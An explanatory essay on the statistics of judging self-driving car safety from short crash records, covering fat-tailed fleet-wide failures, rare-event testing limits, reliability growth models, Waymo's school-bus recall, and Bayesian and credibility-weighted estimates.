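If $N$ is Poisson with mean $m$, and the severities are independent of each other and of $N$, then the mean of $S$ is $m$ times the mean of $X$, and the variance of $S$ is $m$ times the mean of $X^2$. Because $X$ is squared, the largest events affect the variance far more than the mean.

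Suppose human drivers cause 12 deaths per billion miles, roughly the American rate, and a self-driving fleet causes only 2 per billion in ordinary crashes. But once every 10 billion miles, on average, a shared fault makes many of the fleet's cars crash together and kills 200 people. Those events add 20 deaths per billion miles, so the fleet's true rate is 22, nearly twice the human rate.

Over 271 million miles, the distance in Waymo's latest comparison, the chance of no such event is $e^{-0.0271}$, or 97 per cent. The table also includes a fleet whose disasters are half as frequent, which makes it exactly as deadly as human drivers. The table counts each ordinary death as a separate event.

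| | Deaths per billion miles | Chance of no deaths in 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 12 | 4% |
| AVs, 200 killed once every 20 billion miles | 12 | 57% |
| AVs, 200 killed once every 10 billion miles | 22 | 57% |

The AV fleet that is as deadly as human drivers is about 15 times as likely to have a record without a death. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb makes the general point that a fatter tail can make moderately large events less likely but more consequential. A short, clean record can therefore come from either a safe fleet or a fleet whose harm comes in rare, large events.

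The rule of three gives only a loose bound here. With no disaster in 271 million miles, the upper bound is 11 disasters per billion miles. At 200 deaths each, that is about 2,200 deaths per billion miles, more than 180 times the human rate. The fleet would have to drive 30 billion miles to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one disaster. That would take nearly 150 years at Waymo's early 2026 rate of 17 million miles a month, or about one year if AVs did 1 per cent of American driving.

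People argued about such disasters long before robotaxis existed. The online commenter who calculated in 2009 that AVs would need 243.7 million miles without a fatal crash expected to trust them after considerably fewer. Someone objected that even simple AI has weird failure modes, which here meant incidents that kill many people at once, often enough to matter but too rarely for testing to reveal without far more miles. The response was that humans have weird failure modes too, and that AVs only have to be better than humans. The last reply was that human failures don't happen all over the country at the same moment.

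Self-driving cars should be held to the standard of being safer than humans, but the two crash records aren't equally informative. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so a human failure mode that killed 200 people once every 10 billion miles would do so about 300 times a year, and nobody could overlook it. The human death rate therefore includes nearly everything that human drivers do wrong. A self-driving fleet's much shorter record may leave out most of the harm the fleet will eventually cause.

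### Events that reach every car

Quiggin asked how large numbers of AVs could crash at once, and nobody in the thread suggested a mechanism. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists several triggers that could affect many cars together: a leap second or a change to daylight saving time, a flood or blizzard, pedestrians in Halloween costumes, and a coordinated attack on a security flaw.

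Some of these triggers follow the calendar, so miles driven are the wrong measure of exposure to them. A fleet that has operated for five years has been through ten changes to or from daylight saving time, whether it has 50 cars or 5,000. As with the snowstorms, ten clock changes without a failure leave an upper bound of 26 per cent on the chance that the next one causes a failure. A larger fleet provides no more tests of this kind, and more people could die if a clock change does cause a failure.

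### Many kinds of rare surprise

Phil Koopman's best-known argument in this debate is about the variety of dangerous surprises an AV can meet. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary AVs that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. Engineers drive both for a billion miles and try to fix whatever goes wrong.

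If one kind of surprise occurs at rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance that it hasn't appeared in $M$ miles is $e^{-\lambda M}$. If engineers fix every kind perfectly the first time it appears, this is also the expected share of the original risk from that kind that remains.

| Miles driven | Surprises per million miles, 100 kinds | Surprises per million miles, 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
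| 10 million | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| 100 million | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 1 billion | 0.00005 | 0.99 |
| 100 billion | Practically 0 | 0.37 |

After a billion miles, the AV with 100 kinds of surprise has almost none left. Engineers have fixed about 995 faults in the other AV, but it still has a surprise every 1.01 million miles. This is Koopman's heavy-tail ceiling, where a company can fix a long list of real faults and make almost no difference to safety.

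The ceiling limits how much safer the cars can become through driving, failing and fixing, but it doesn't make their measured failure rate wrong. Before any fixes, both AVs have one surprise per million miles, and a count measures that rate equally well however many kinds of surprise there are. So if rare surprises are about as harmful as common ones, variety alone doesn't undermine a comparison like Waymo's 183 injury crashes against 1,024. Variety matters when the rarest kinds are also the deadliest, or when the fleet moves somewhere with different surprises.

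Real AVs probably fall between Koopman's two extremes. Suppose that kinds of failure ten times as rare are $10^\beta$ times as numerous. After long testing, the remaining failure rate is then proportional to $M^{-(1-\beta)}$, where $M$ is the number of miles tested. Ten times as many miles cut the rate to a tenth if $\beta=0$, to about a third if $\beta=0.5$, and to about four fifths if $\beta=0.9$.

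Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that the failure rates of faults in ordinary software are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They cite estimates for IBM and Stratus operating systems in which the spread, $\sigma$, is between about 2.6 and 3.5. At $\sigma=3$, the middle 95 per cent of faults differ in failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. But in a log-normal distribution, faults become scarce at extremely low failure rates, so fixing faults keeps improving reliability. An AV's surprises depend on what happens in the street as well as on its code, so they may be more varied than this.

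An earlier paper gives a limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, consider a fault with rate $\lambda$. It contributes to future failures only if it has gone unnoticed so far, so its expected contribution after $M$ miles is $\lambda e^{-\lambda M}$. A common fault has probably shown itself already, and a very rare one will seldom do harm. The worst case is in between, at $\lambda=1/M$, so $N$ faults together have an expected failure rate of at most

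$$\frac{N}{eM}.$$

After 271 million miles, each fault can contribute at most 1.36 failures per billion miles. Nine faults could be enough to match the human death rate if every failure killed one person, and one could be enough if each failure killed 200. The formula assumes that driving conditions stay the same, that engineers correct each fault as soon as it appears, and that the correction doesn't affect other faults. It also requires an estimate of $N$, the number of faults. For Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise, the limit after a billion miles is 37 surprises per million miles, which is useless because the AV started with only one per million miles.

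### When fixing faults works

An online essay, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, goes further than Koopman and argues that fixing problems as they come up can't handle long tails at all. Its example is a fire insurer with revenue of $2.5 million a month that faces claims of around $N$ million every $N^{1.5}$ months. According to the essay, the expected loss is infinite and stays infinite even if the insurer prevents every kind of fire that happens once a year or once a decade.

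The insurer's numbers, read in the most natural way, don't support this. If claims of at least $N$ million come every $N^{1.5}$ months, they average $3 million a month. Claims of at least $25 million come about once a decade, and preventing every smaller fire would reduce the average to $0.6 million and make the company profitable. The essay's conclusion requires a fatter tail, with an exponent of 1 or less. Whether it is enough to fix the problems we have seen therefore depends on how fat the tail is, which is hard to judge from a short record.

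Commenters on the essay pointed out that an insurer's liability is capped. The writer agreed, and said that long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with limited consequences. For a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which might interact badly, the writer counted a trillion places where problems could occur. There are actually 1.2 billion different sets of six, which is still far too many to check one by one. A commenter replied that having many possible failures doesn't make failure likely. That is a good objection, because the combined rate of faults can't be inferred from how many are possible. But with so many possible faults, fixing them individually would be slow.

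Individual fixes may also fail. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause may be end-to-end machine learning, in which one large network learns the whole driving task and engineers can't easily find and change a single faulty behavior.

Liu and Feng (2022) give a statistical reason why training on rare events is hard in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. If only one situation in a million helps a network learn to avoid crashes, the estimate of how to improve the network can have a million times the variance it would have if engineers could pick out the useful situations. Simulation can make rare situations more common, but Koopman, Kane and Black point out that engineers still have to know which ones to simulate. A car can pass every simulated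 test and still have faults that those tests cannot find.

Faults that hardly matter to a small fleet can become a regular problem for a large one. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, credits Koopman with observing that very rare events become visible when a company puts many more cars on the road. A surprise that comes up once every 100 billion miles would happen about once in 500 years at Waymo's early-2026 mileage, but about 30 times a year if the same software did all the driving in the United States.

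### Estimating what nobody has seen

Repeated surprises give some information about unseen ones. If a fleet keeps meeting the same few kinds of trouble, it has probably met most of what there is. If nearly every failure is new, much more is probably waiting. The Good-Turing estimate turns this into a number. As Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, explain, it divides the number of kinds seen exactly once, $f_1$, by the number of observations, $n$:

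$$P(\text{next one is of a new kind})\approx\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

This works because a surprise whose kind appears only once in the record would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ surprises meet this condition.

Suppose engineers record 1,000 surprises in each of Koopman's AVs without fixing anything. In the AV with 100 kinds of surprise, each kind has appeared about ten times and almost none has appeared only once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the AV with 100,000 kinds, about 990 have appeared once, so the estimate is 99 per cent. Both estimates are very close to the true values. But after only ten surprises, the estimates would average 91 and nearly 100 per cent, which are too close to tell the two AVs apart.

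In practice, a fault that engineers fix after its first failure looks like a one-off, even if it would have recurred often without the fix. Waymo recalled its cars after a single collision with a utility pole, and that count doesn't show how often the old software would have hit other poles. Engineers could estimate this by replaying later drives in simulation with the old software. If every fix works, they could also simply use the current failure rate, which measures the remaining risk directly because all the failures that still happen are of new kinds.

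The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. Pal and colleagues started with 14 activities in data from wearable movement sensors. When they also distinguished the sensor's tilt and the movement's intensity, they had 78 kinds. With still finer distinctions, about 95 per cent of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. In driving, a cyclist carrying a ladder at dusk could be a new kind of situation or just another cyclist. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes wouldn't have prevented it.

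Li and colleagues, writing about AI systems in general, such as coding agents, developed an upper bound on the chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure. Testers can check the bound after every session and stop as soon as it is low enough, and it will still hold with the stated confidence. An ordinary bound would not if a company recalculated it after every mile and stopped when it liked the answer.

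The method works for any distribution of failures, including a fat-tailed one, because the bound falls only when new kinds of failure stop appearing. Li and colleagues note that a bound set without looking at the data could not be useful, since some distribution always has a tail heavy enough to keep nearly all its failures unseen. The standard version requires test sessions that are independent and typical of later use. Li and colleagues extend it to cases where testing differs from later use in a known way, but nobody can make that adjustment for conditions that the tests left out. The bound also covers only the probability of a new failure, not the number of people it might kill.

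Tests of whether a list of driving situations is complete have a similar limit. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set. A data set of a given size can show, with a chosen confidence, that it includes every category above some minimum frequency, but it can't rule out rarer ones. Koopman's AV with 100 kinds of surprise would have to drive about 760 million miles to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting all of them. The one with 100,000 kinds would need about 1.4 trillion miles, roughly half of what Americans drive in a year.

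### What the central limit theorem needs

Quiggin's appeal to the central limit theorem assumed independence, which Al disputed. But the theorem can hold under some dependence, so the more serious problem is that the record may not include enough of the rare failures that matter.

For the 22 verdicts it doesn't. The usual margin of error from the normal approximation is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

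where $\hat p$ is the observed share. With no verdicts against the AV, $\hat p$ is zero and so is the margin of error. The approximation therefore implies that the AV is certainly never at fault, while the exact upper bound is 12.7 per cent. Quiggin's original calculation avoids this mistake because it doesn't use the normal distribution.

The theorem also requires a finite variance, which a yes/no verdict always has. If harm follows a power law with $\alpha$ of 2 or less, its variance is infinite and the distribution of total harm never approaches a bell curve. The number of deaths has an upper limit, so its variance is finite, but Taleb argues that variables with a very high limit, such as the number of victims in a catastrophe, behave in practice as if they had none.

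The death count of the imaginary fleet that kills 200 people once every 10 billion miles has a finite variance, but the theorem still doesn't help. Over 271 million miles, 97 per cent of the fleet's possible records include no disaster and average 2 deaths per billion miles. The other 3 per cent average at least 740. The true rate of 22 lies between the two groups, where almost no record falls. Estimating the human death rate with a standard error of 20 per cent takes about 2 billion miles if people die one at a time. Estimating this fleet's rate with the same precision would take about 207 billion.

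Quiggin's appeal to large numbers works much better for ordinary injury crashes. Waymo has had 183 of them, none of which can dominate the total, and the normal approximation is good enough for a count of that size.

### How bad could the tail be?

The imaginary fleet shows that a fleet can have a good record and a terrible average, but not that such a fleet is likely. A single car can kill only a limited number of people, so a disaster on that scale would require many cars to fail together. Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in November 2026. If all of them had an injury crash at once, and 0.47 per cent of those crashes were fatal, as for human drivers, there would be about 21 fatal crashes. At 3.9 per cent, the highest share consistent with Waymo's record, there would be 175. A disaster that killed 200 would therefore require the whole fleet to crash in an unusually deadly way, though crashes of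 ordinary severity would be enough if the fleet were ten times as large.

Companies and regulators can also stop a fleet, as they did after Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. In the example, ordinary crashes cause 2 deaths per billion miles, so the fleet is safer than human drivers as long as a disaster every 10 billion miles kills fewer than 100 people. Stopping the cars after the first few deaths would easily keep the toll below 100 if the deaths came over several days, but it would help much less if the cars all crashed within a minute. Koopman, Kane and Black compare such events to a computer attack that uses a flaw before anyone has had time to fix it. A reply to a comment on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty software in August 2012 and was ruined in the roughly 45 minutes it took to fix the problem.

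Another objection is that anyone can allege an unseen disaster against any technology, because no finite record can rule one out. Many new human-driven cars also share software that can apply the brakes, so if the mere possibility of disaster were enough to reject AVs, it would be enough to reject those cars too. To show that the imaginary fleet resembles a real one, a critic would have to explain what could make so many cars crash and why it would add at least 10 deaths per billion miles. Al didn't attempt this, and the crash record can't supply the explanation. Judging how plausible such a mechanism is requires prior knowledge.

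Koopman asks whether companies can catch enough rare situations for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He doesn't claim that AVs must handle all of them to be safe, but he thinks robotaxis are at least a decade from an acceptable level of risk, if they can reach it at all. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards may cost too much, even when all the evidence about known hazards looks good. For Waymo, this warning applies more to deaths and fleet-wide failures, where there is little data, than to ordinary injuries.

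Companies could provide better evidence about both kinds of tail. To show how varied the failures are, they could publish each new kind of failure with the mileage at which it first appeared. If driving conditions stayed the same, a list that grew ever more slowly would be a good sign. Companies could also test how the cars respond to situations they don't recognise. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* argues that an AV needs to detect surprises and remain safe even when it hasn't been trained for them. A car that reliably did this wouldn't need a separate fix for every rare situation.

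AVs that detect a difficulty can currently request help from a remote assistant. Koopman considers the assistants essential to safety, but points out that the car has to detect when it needs help, and that a power cut could cause many cars to request it at once. The number of assistants on duty then matters as much as the software. A company could stage such a surge to measure how long cars wait for help.

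The useful count for fleet-wide disasters is how many storms, outages and clock changes the fleet has been through, and how many cars were driving each time. Limits on how many cars can fail together would help even more, because they don't depend on estimating a tiny probability. If a company installs new software on 50 cars first and watches them for a week, a fault that makes every car crash on the first day can crash only those 50.

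## Software updates and new roads: when an old record still counts

Trying new software on a few cars first limits the harm it can do, but provides little evidence about its crash rate. NHTSA (2025) put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, when it had about 3,000 cars. At the same mileage per car, 50 cars would cover about 33,000 miles in a week. Even if none of them crashed, the upper bound on their crash rate would be about 90 per million miles. The rest of the evidence has to come from older software, and often from other cities.

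If every software update resets the count to zero, each version may be replaced before it has driven far enough to show anything about rare crashes. Keeping one count across all updates avoids this, but the resulting crash rate is an average that includes versions no longer in use.

Resetting the count after an update matters much less for common crashes than for rare ones. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo has about 11 injury crashes a month, and human drivers would have about 64 over the same distance. With 11 crashes, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 28 per cent of the human rate, so Waymo could restart its injury count every month and still show a large advantage. For deaths, Waymo would need 16 months to drive RAND's 275 million miles, with no update and no fatal crash in that time.

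A crash count that is never reset can hide a serious deterioration. Suppose an update at the start of July 2026 had made Waymo's cars as dangerous as human drivers. By the end of the month, Waymo's total would have been 247 injury crashes in 288 million miles, still 77 per cent below the human rate. The problem would have been clear from July's count alone, which would have been 64 crashes instead of 11.

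Ladkin and Bishop discussed this after the Uber death in 2018. Ladkin wrote that a company may change its technology after a crash so that the same crash would not happen again. People counting crashes can then restart from zero, and can keep doing so indefinitely. Bishop agreed that counting all the crashes together gives only the average of a rate that may be improving. But he added that the cars were driving in easy conditions, with mild weather and reasonable roads, so the average could get worse as they moved into harder ones.

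These two effects can cancel out. Suppose a fleet has 1 crash per million miles in the suburbs and 3 downtown, and does 90 per cent of its driving in the suburbs. Its overall rate is 1.2. A year later, better software has halved both rates, but the fleet now does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, so its overall rate is still 1.2. Anyone looking only at the overall rate would miss the improvement.

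Ladkin is right that a fix can make a particular crash irrelevant to the future. But the fix may leave most of the program unchanged, and restarting the record from zero discards the evidence about those unchanged parts. The difficulty is knowing which parts they are.

### Forecasting from a trend

Reliability growth models account for software changes. They assume that each fault causes failures at random, and that engineers try to fix a fault after it causes a failure. As engineers remove faults, the gaps between failures should grow, and the models extend that trend forward.

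The models disagree about how quickly the failure rate falls. In the Goel–Okumoto model there is a limited supply of faults and the rate falls exponentially. In the Musa–Okumoto model the frequent faults come out first and later fixes achieve less. After $t$ miles the rates are

$$\lambda_{GO}=\lambda_0e^{-bt},\qquad \lambda_{MO}=\frac{\lambda_0}{1+ct},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting rate and $b$ and $c$ set the speed of improvement. If both rates halve in the first 100,000 miles, then after a million miles the first is 1/1,024 of its starting value and the second is 1/11. Two models that agree fairly well on the early data can therefore make very different forecasts.

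Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tried eight such models on 51 months of Waymo's road tests. The failures were 528 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to the backup driver. After each one, the models forecast the median distance to the next, using only the earlier data. (Waymo had reported monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and checked whether this affected the results.)

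They then compared the forecasts with what happened. When a model gives a 30 per cent chance that the next disengagement will come within a certain distance, that should happen about 30 per cent of the time. Most of the models failed this check. Some, including Goel–Okumoto, were consistently too optimistic, and others were too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto had the least bias.

The researchers used each model's past errors to correct its later forecasts. This greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, although Musa–Okumoto's forecasts became slightly too pessimistic. After the 400th disengagement, four of the corrected models had assigned more probability to the distances that actually occurred than the corrected Goel–Okumoto had. The best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

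The disengagement figure may help a company plan its tests, but it doesn't measure safety. A backup driver may take over when no crash was coming, or may fail to prevent a crash because they trust the software too much. Zhao and colleagues warn that judging companies by disengagements gives them a reason to reduce disengagements instead of danger. They also point out that even a perfect forecasting record doesn't show that the latest update is safe. If that update made the software much worse, the forecast wouldn't change until the next failure.

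A later attempt, *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025), did not produce a forecast. It studied disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies, in cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021. The rate rose at first and fell after about six months, and the standard model, which describes steady change in one direction, fitted poorly. Disengagements caused by perception problems did not become rarer. The researchers had no information about software versions, so they assumed that all the cars had the same one.

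### Arguing from the software before the change

Another approach is to ask how much confidence in the old version should carry over to the new one. Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, have worked on this for several years. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes two versions of the argument. One combines the old version's safe driving with evidence that the change was an improvement. The other starts with some confidence that the software is free of faults, and shows how the old version's driving can strengthen the case for the new version when it has few miles.

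Suppose we are 95 per cent sure that the old software has at most 0.1 crashes of some kind per million miles, and 90 per cent sure that the new software is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15 per cent, so we can be at least 85 per cent sure that the new software also has at most 0.1 such crashes per million miles.

Now suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that the new rate is below 1 per million. In the worst case, the remaining 15 per cent of the probability belongs to rates just above 1, and the good rates are all at 0.1. After $t$ million miles without a crash, our confidence is at least

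$$\frac{0.85e^{-0.1t}}{0.85e^{-0.1t}+0.15e^{-t}},$$

which reaches 95 per cent at about 1.3 million miles. Without the old record, the rule of three would require 3 million. But if we are only 50 per cent sure that the update did no harm, the same calculation requires 3.5 million miles, and the old record saves nothing. The argument therefore depends on good evidence about the update itself, such as tests of the new software on situations the old software handled well.

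### The school buses

A 2025 update to Waymo's software shows how hard it can be to get that evidence. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature came into conflict with the stopping rule after the release of 20 August, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software could now treat a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on past the stop arm.

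Waymo's software had driven more than 100 million miles by the end of July. If the fault appeared only with the August release, as Waymo says, it could not have shown up in any of those miles. A week's trial of the release on 50 cars would probably have missed it too. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, or about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, the 50 cars would have had about a 3 per cent chance of getting a citation during the trial.

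Waymo identified its first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. In December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, Waymo decided on a recall, and it filed the report on 10 December. None of the cars had hit anybody, so this fault would not have shown up in a crash count, just as the cars that entered closed freeway lanes did not.

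The number of known cases depended on who checked for them. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Austin school district's bus drivers hadn't told the district about any cases. The district found them by checking video from the buses' stop-arm cameras after hearing of an incident in Georgia. By late November it had documented 19, the number NHTSA's Tanya Topka cited in an email asking Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo would not suspend service in school districts because it believed the fix was sufficient.

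Atlanta's schools recorded six more incidents between May and 11 November, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first was in May, the August release can't have caused all of them. Austin's count also starts in the first week of classes in August, about a month before most of the fleet had the release.

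The incidents continued after the fix. Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. That meant five more incidents in about five school weeks, after 19 in roughly the first 14. At the old rate, a five-week period would have five or fewer incidents about a third of the time, so these numbers can't show whether the fix helped. Waymo claimed "material improvement" in a statement to Fox 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Koopman (2026) replied in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that improvement is easier for someone who starts out ten times worse than they need to be, and that the incidents had not stopped.

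At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. The car was right to stop at first, so a software fix that only stopped it from factoring in whether it was blocking the bus wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

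In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and the agency aims to identify what caused the later reports, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

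The fix didn't end the problem, but the rate of incidents may still have fallen, even though most of them came after it. Waymo drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and about 85 million between January and May 2026. If its cars had kept passing stopped school buses at the same rate per mile, more than 80 per cent of the incidents in those two periods would have come after the fix. If the share was just over half, the rate fell by nearly 80 per cent. A better comparison would use the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, but nobody has published that figure.

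Waymo's statement that it received no citations from April to early November 2026 is stronger evidence than it may seem. It received about 1.7 a week in autumn 2025, and at that rate it would have received about 34 over the roughly 20 school weeks in the later period. By the rule of three, receiving none puts the upper bound on the new rate at 9 per cent of the old one. This assumes that Waymo's statement is complete and that the police kept ticketing its cars as before. Citations also leave out many incidents. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, while the two districts documented 25 violations by late November.

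NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if most of the later incidents happened before the end of March. In that case, the November fix wasn't enough, and much of the improvement came from changes Waymo made afterwards. Counting incidents by software version would settle this.

### Using one city's record in another

Even unchanged software may crash more often in a new city, so a fleet's old record may understate its risk there. Insurers use credibility weighting to set prices for customers with short records. They combine a customer's own claim rate with the average for similar customers, and give the customer's own record more weight as it grows.

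Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. For a city with $w$ million miles, the classical formula is

$$\text{estimate}=Z\times\text{own rate}+(1-Z)\times\text{overall rate},\qquad Z=\frac{w}{w+K}.$$

$K$ is the variation within cities divided by the variation between them. If cities differ greatly, $K$ is small and a city's own record soon outweighs the overall rate. If the numbers within each city vary a lot, $K$ is large and the overall rate counts for more.

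In Austin, Jang has 74 crashes in 7.29 million miles, or 10.15 per million, and the overall rate is 5.59. Austin's weight $Z$ is 0.115, so the estimate is

$$0.115\times10.15+0.885\times5.59\approx6.1.$$

The weight implies that $K$ is about 56 million miles, which is how far Waymo would have to drive in a city before the city's own record counted for half of the estimate. $K$ is this large because Jang estimated the variation within cities from the differences between software versions and quarters, which were much larger than chance alone would produce. If crashes within each city followed the Poisson model, Austin's weight would be about 0.9 and its estimate about 9.7.

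Weighting heavily towards the average probably gave the better answer here, because Jang's mileage figure for Austin looks too low. Jang divided Waymo's miles in the period among cities according to each city's share of all Waymo's driving up to the end of 2025. But Waymo had hardly driven in Austin before 2025, so Austin's share of recent miles was larger. Waymo had driven about 11 million miles there by December 2025 and 21 million by June 2026, which suggests at least 12 million in Jang's period. The crash rate would then be about 6 per million miles, close to the weighted estimate.

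Jang then extended the method to software versions and to similarity between cities. A neural network compared the cities' roads, population and past crashes, and the model gave more weight to data from similar cities. Jang left out each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Treating all cities as identical gave very poor predictions, especially for Phoenix, where the crash rate was about half the average. But the similarity measure did no better than simply allowing cities to differ. Jang calculates that a test would need about 12 cities to have a good chance of detecting an advantage.

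The model's forecasts for new cities are very uncertain. It predicts 0.98 crashes per million miles for Denver, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.20 to 3.9. For Miami it predicts 0.68, with an interval of 0.045 to 11.3, so the upper limit is about 250 times the lower. Local driving changes the forecast quickly. The Miami forecast would fall to 0.30 if the first million miles there had no crashes, and rise to 2.1 if they had three.

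All these forecasts for new cities are well below 2.9, the lowest rate in the four existing cities. In the fitted model, the software version behind most of the crashes multiplies the rate by about six, and the forecasts are probably low because they appear to leave that out. The factor of six is doubtful, because Jang describes dividing the miles by city but not by version. A version that drove most of the miles would have most of the crashes even if it was no more dangerous than the others. Waymo could remove this doubt by publishing its miles for each version in each city.

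### What a coarse record leaves out

Salako and Muhammad show that using a record with missing details can be unsafe even when the analysis is pessimistic. They consider a safety monitor inside an AV that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a coarse record gives only the total number of failures.

Suppose a good monitor raises a false alarm once in a million decisions and misses a danger once in a billion, while a bad one makes each error once in 10,000 decisions. On any given decision, the bad monitor is about 200 times as likely as the good one to fail in some way, and 100,000 times as likely to miss a danger. If we see a missed danger but count it only as a failure, we will greatly underestimate the evidence that the monitor is bad.

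The paper measures this with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that an assessor's evidence allows. Before any failure, knowing the types makes no difference. After one failure, the assessor needs many more correct decisions to regain the same confidence. In one example, an assessor who knows the type needs about 10 trillion, roughly a thousand times the number calculated from the coarse record. If, for all the assessor knows, a good monitor would never make that type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough.

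These figures are for single decisions by one component, and the paper doesn't convert them into crashes per mile. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions, unless someone extends the model. They suggest recording the software version and driving conditions with each decision. That would show which parts of an old record still apply.

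The school-bus count has the same weakness. It combines errors that need different remedies, such as a car misunderstanding a stopped bus and a remote assistant giving a car the wrong answer. If most of the incidents after November 2025 were like the one on 12 January, the software fix may have worked and the remote assistance needed attention. If most were like those in September, the fix failed.

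## What prior knowledge can add to a clean record

A new software version or a new city starts with a short record, so people's conclusions about it depend heavily on what they believed beforehand. Al's objection raised the same problem for GM's 22 crashes. John Quiggin answered that "however you formulate the model", 22 human failures and no AV failures should give high confidence that $p$, the AV's probability of failure, is below $q$, the human one. (The published comment breaks off at the letter $p$. Al guessed the rest, and Quiggin accepted the guess.)

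We can use Bayes' rule to test what prior knowledge adds to a clean record. We start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before we look at the record. We then multiply each probability by the chance that such a rate would produce the record, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the probabilities we should assign to the failure rates after seeing the record.

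### Quiggin's reply as a calculation

Suppose AVs and humans have driven the same distance, their failures follow the Poisson model, and we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely for both. Let $a$ and $h$ be the numbers of failures we would expect from AVs and humans over that distance. After no AV failures and 22 human ones, the posterior for $a$ is $e^{-a}$ and the posterior for $h$ is $h^{22}e^{-h}/22!$. The probability that the AV is the worse driver is

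$$P(a>h)=\int_0^\infty e^{-h}\,\frac{h^{22}e^{-h}}{22!}\,dh=2^{-23},$$

or about 1 in 8.4 million. Another common prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to low rates and makes it 1 in 36 million.

A long enough clean record should persuade even someone who strongly doubts that AVs are safer than humans. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that AVs fail exactly as often as humans, and gives a 0.1 per cent chance that they fail a tenth as often. Over a distance in which humans would average 22 failures, the chance of no AV failures is $e^{-22}$ if the rates are equal and $e^{-2.2}$, or 11 per cent, if AVs fail a tenth as often. If the AVs have no failures over that distance, the odds shift from 999 to 1 against the lower failure rate to about 400,000 to 1 in its favour.

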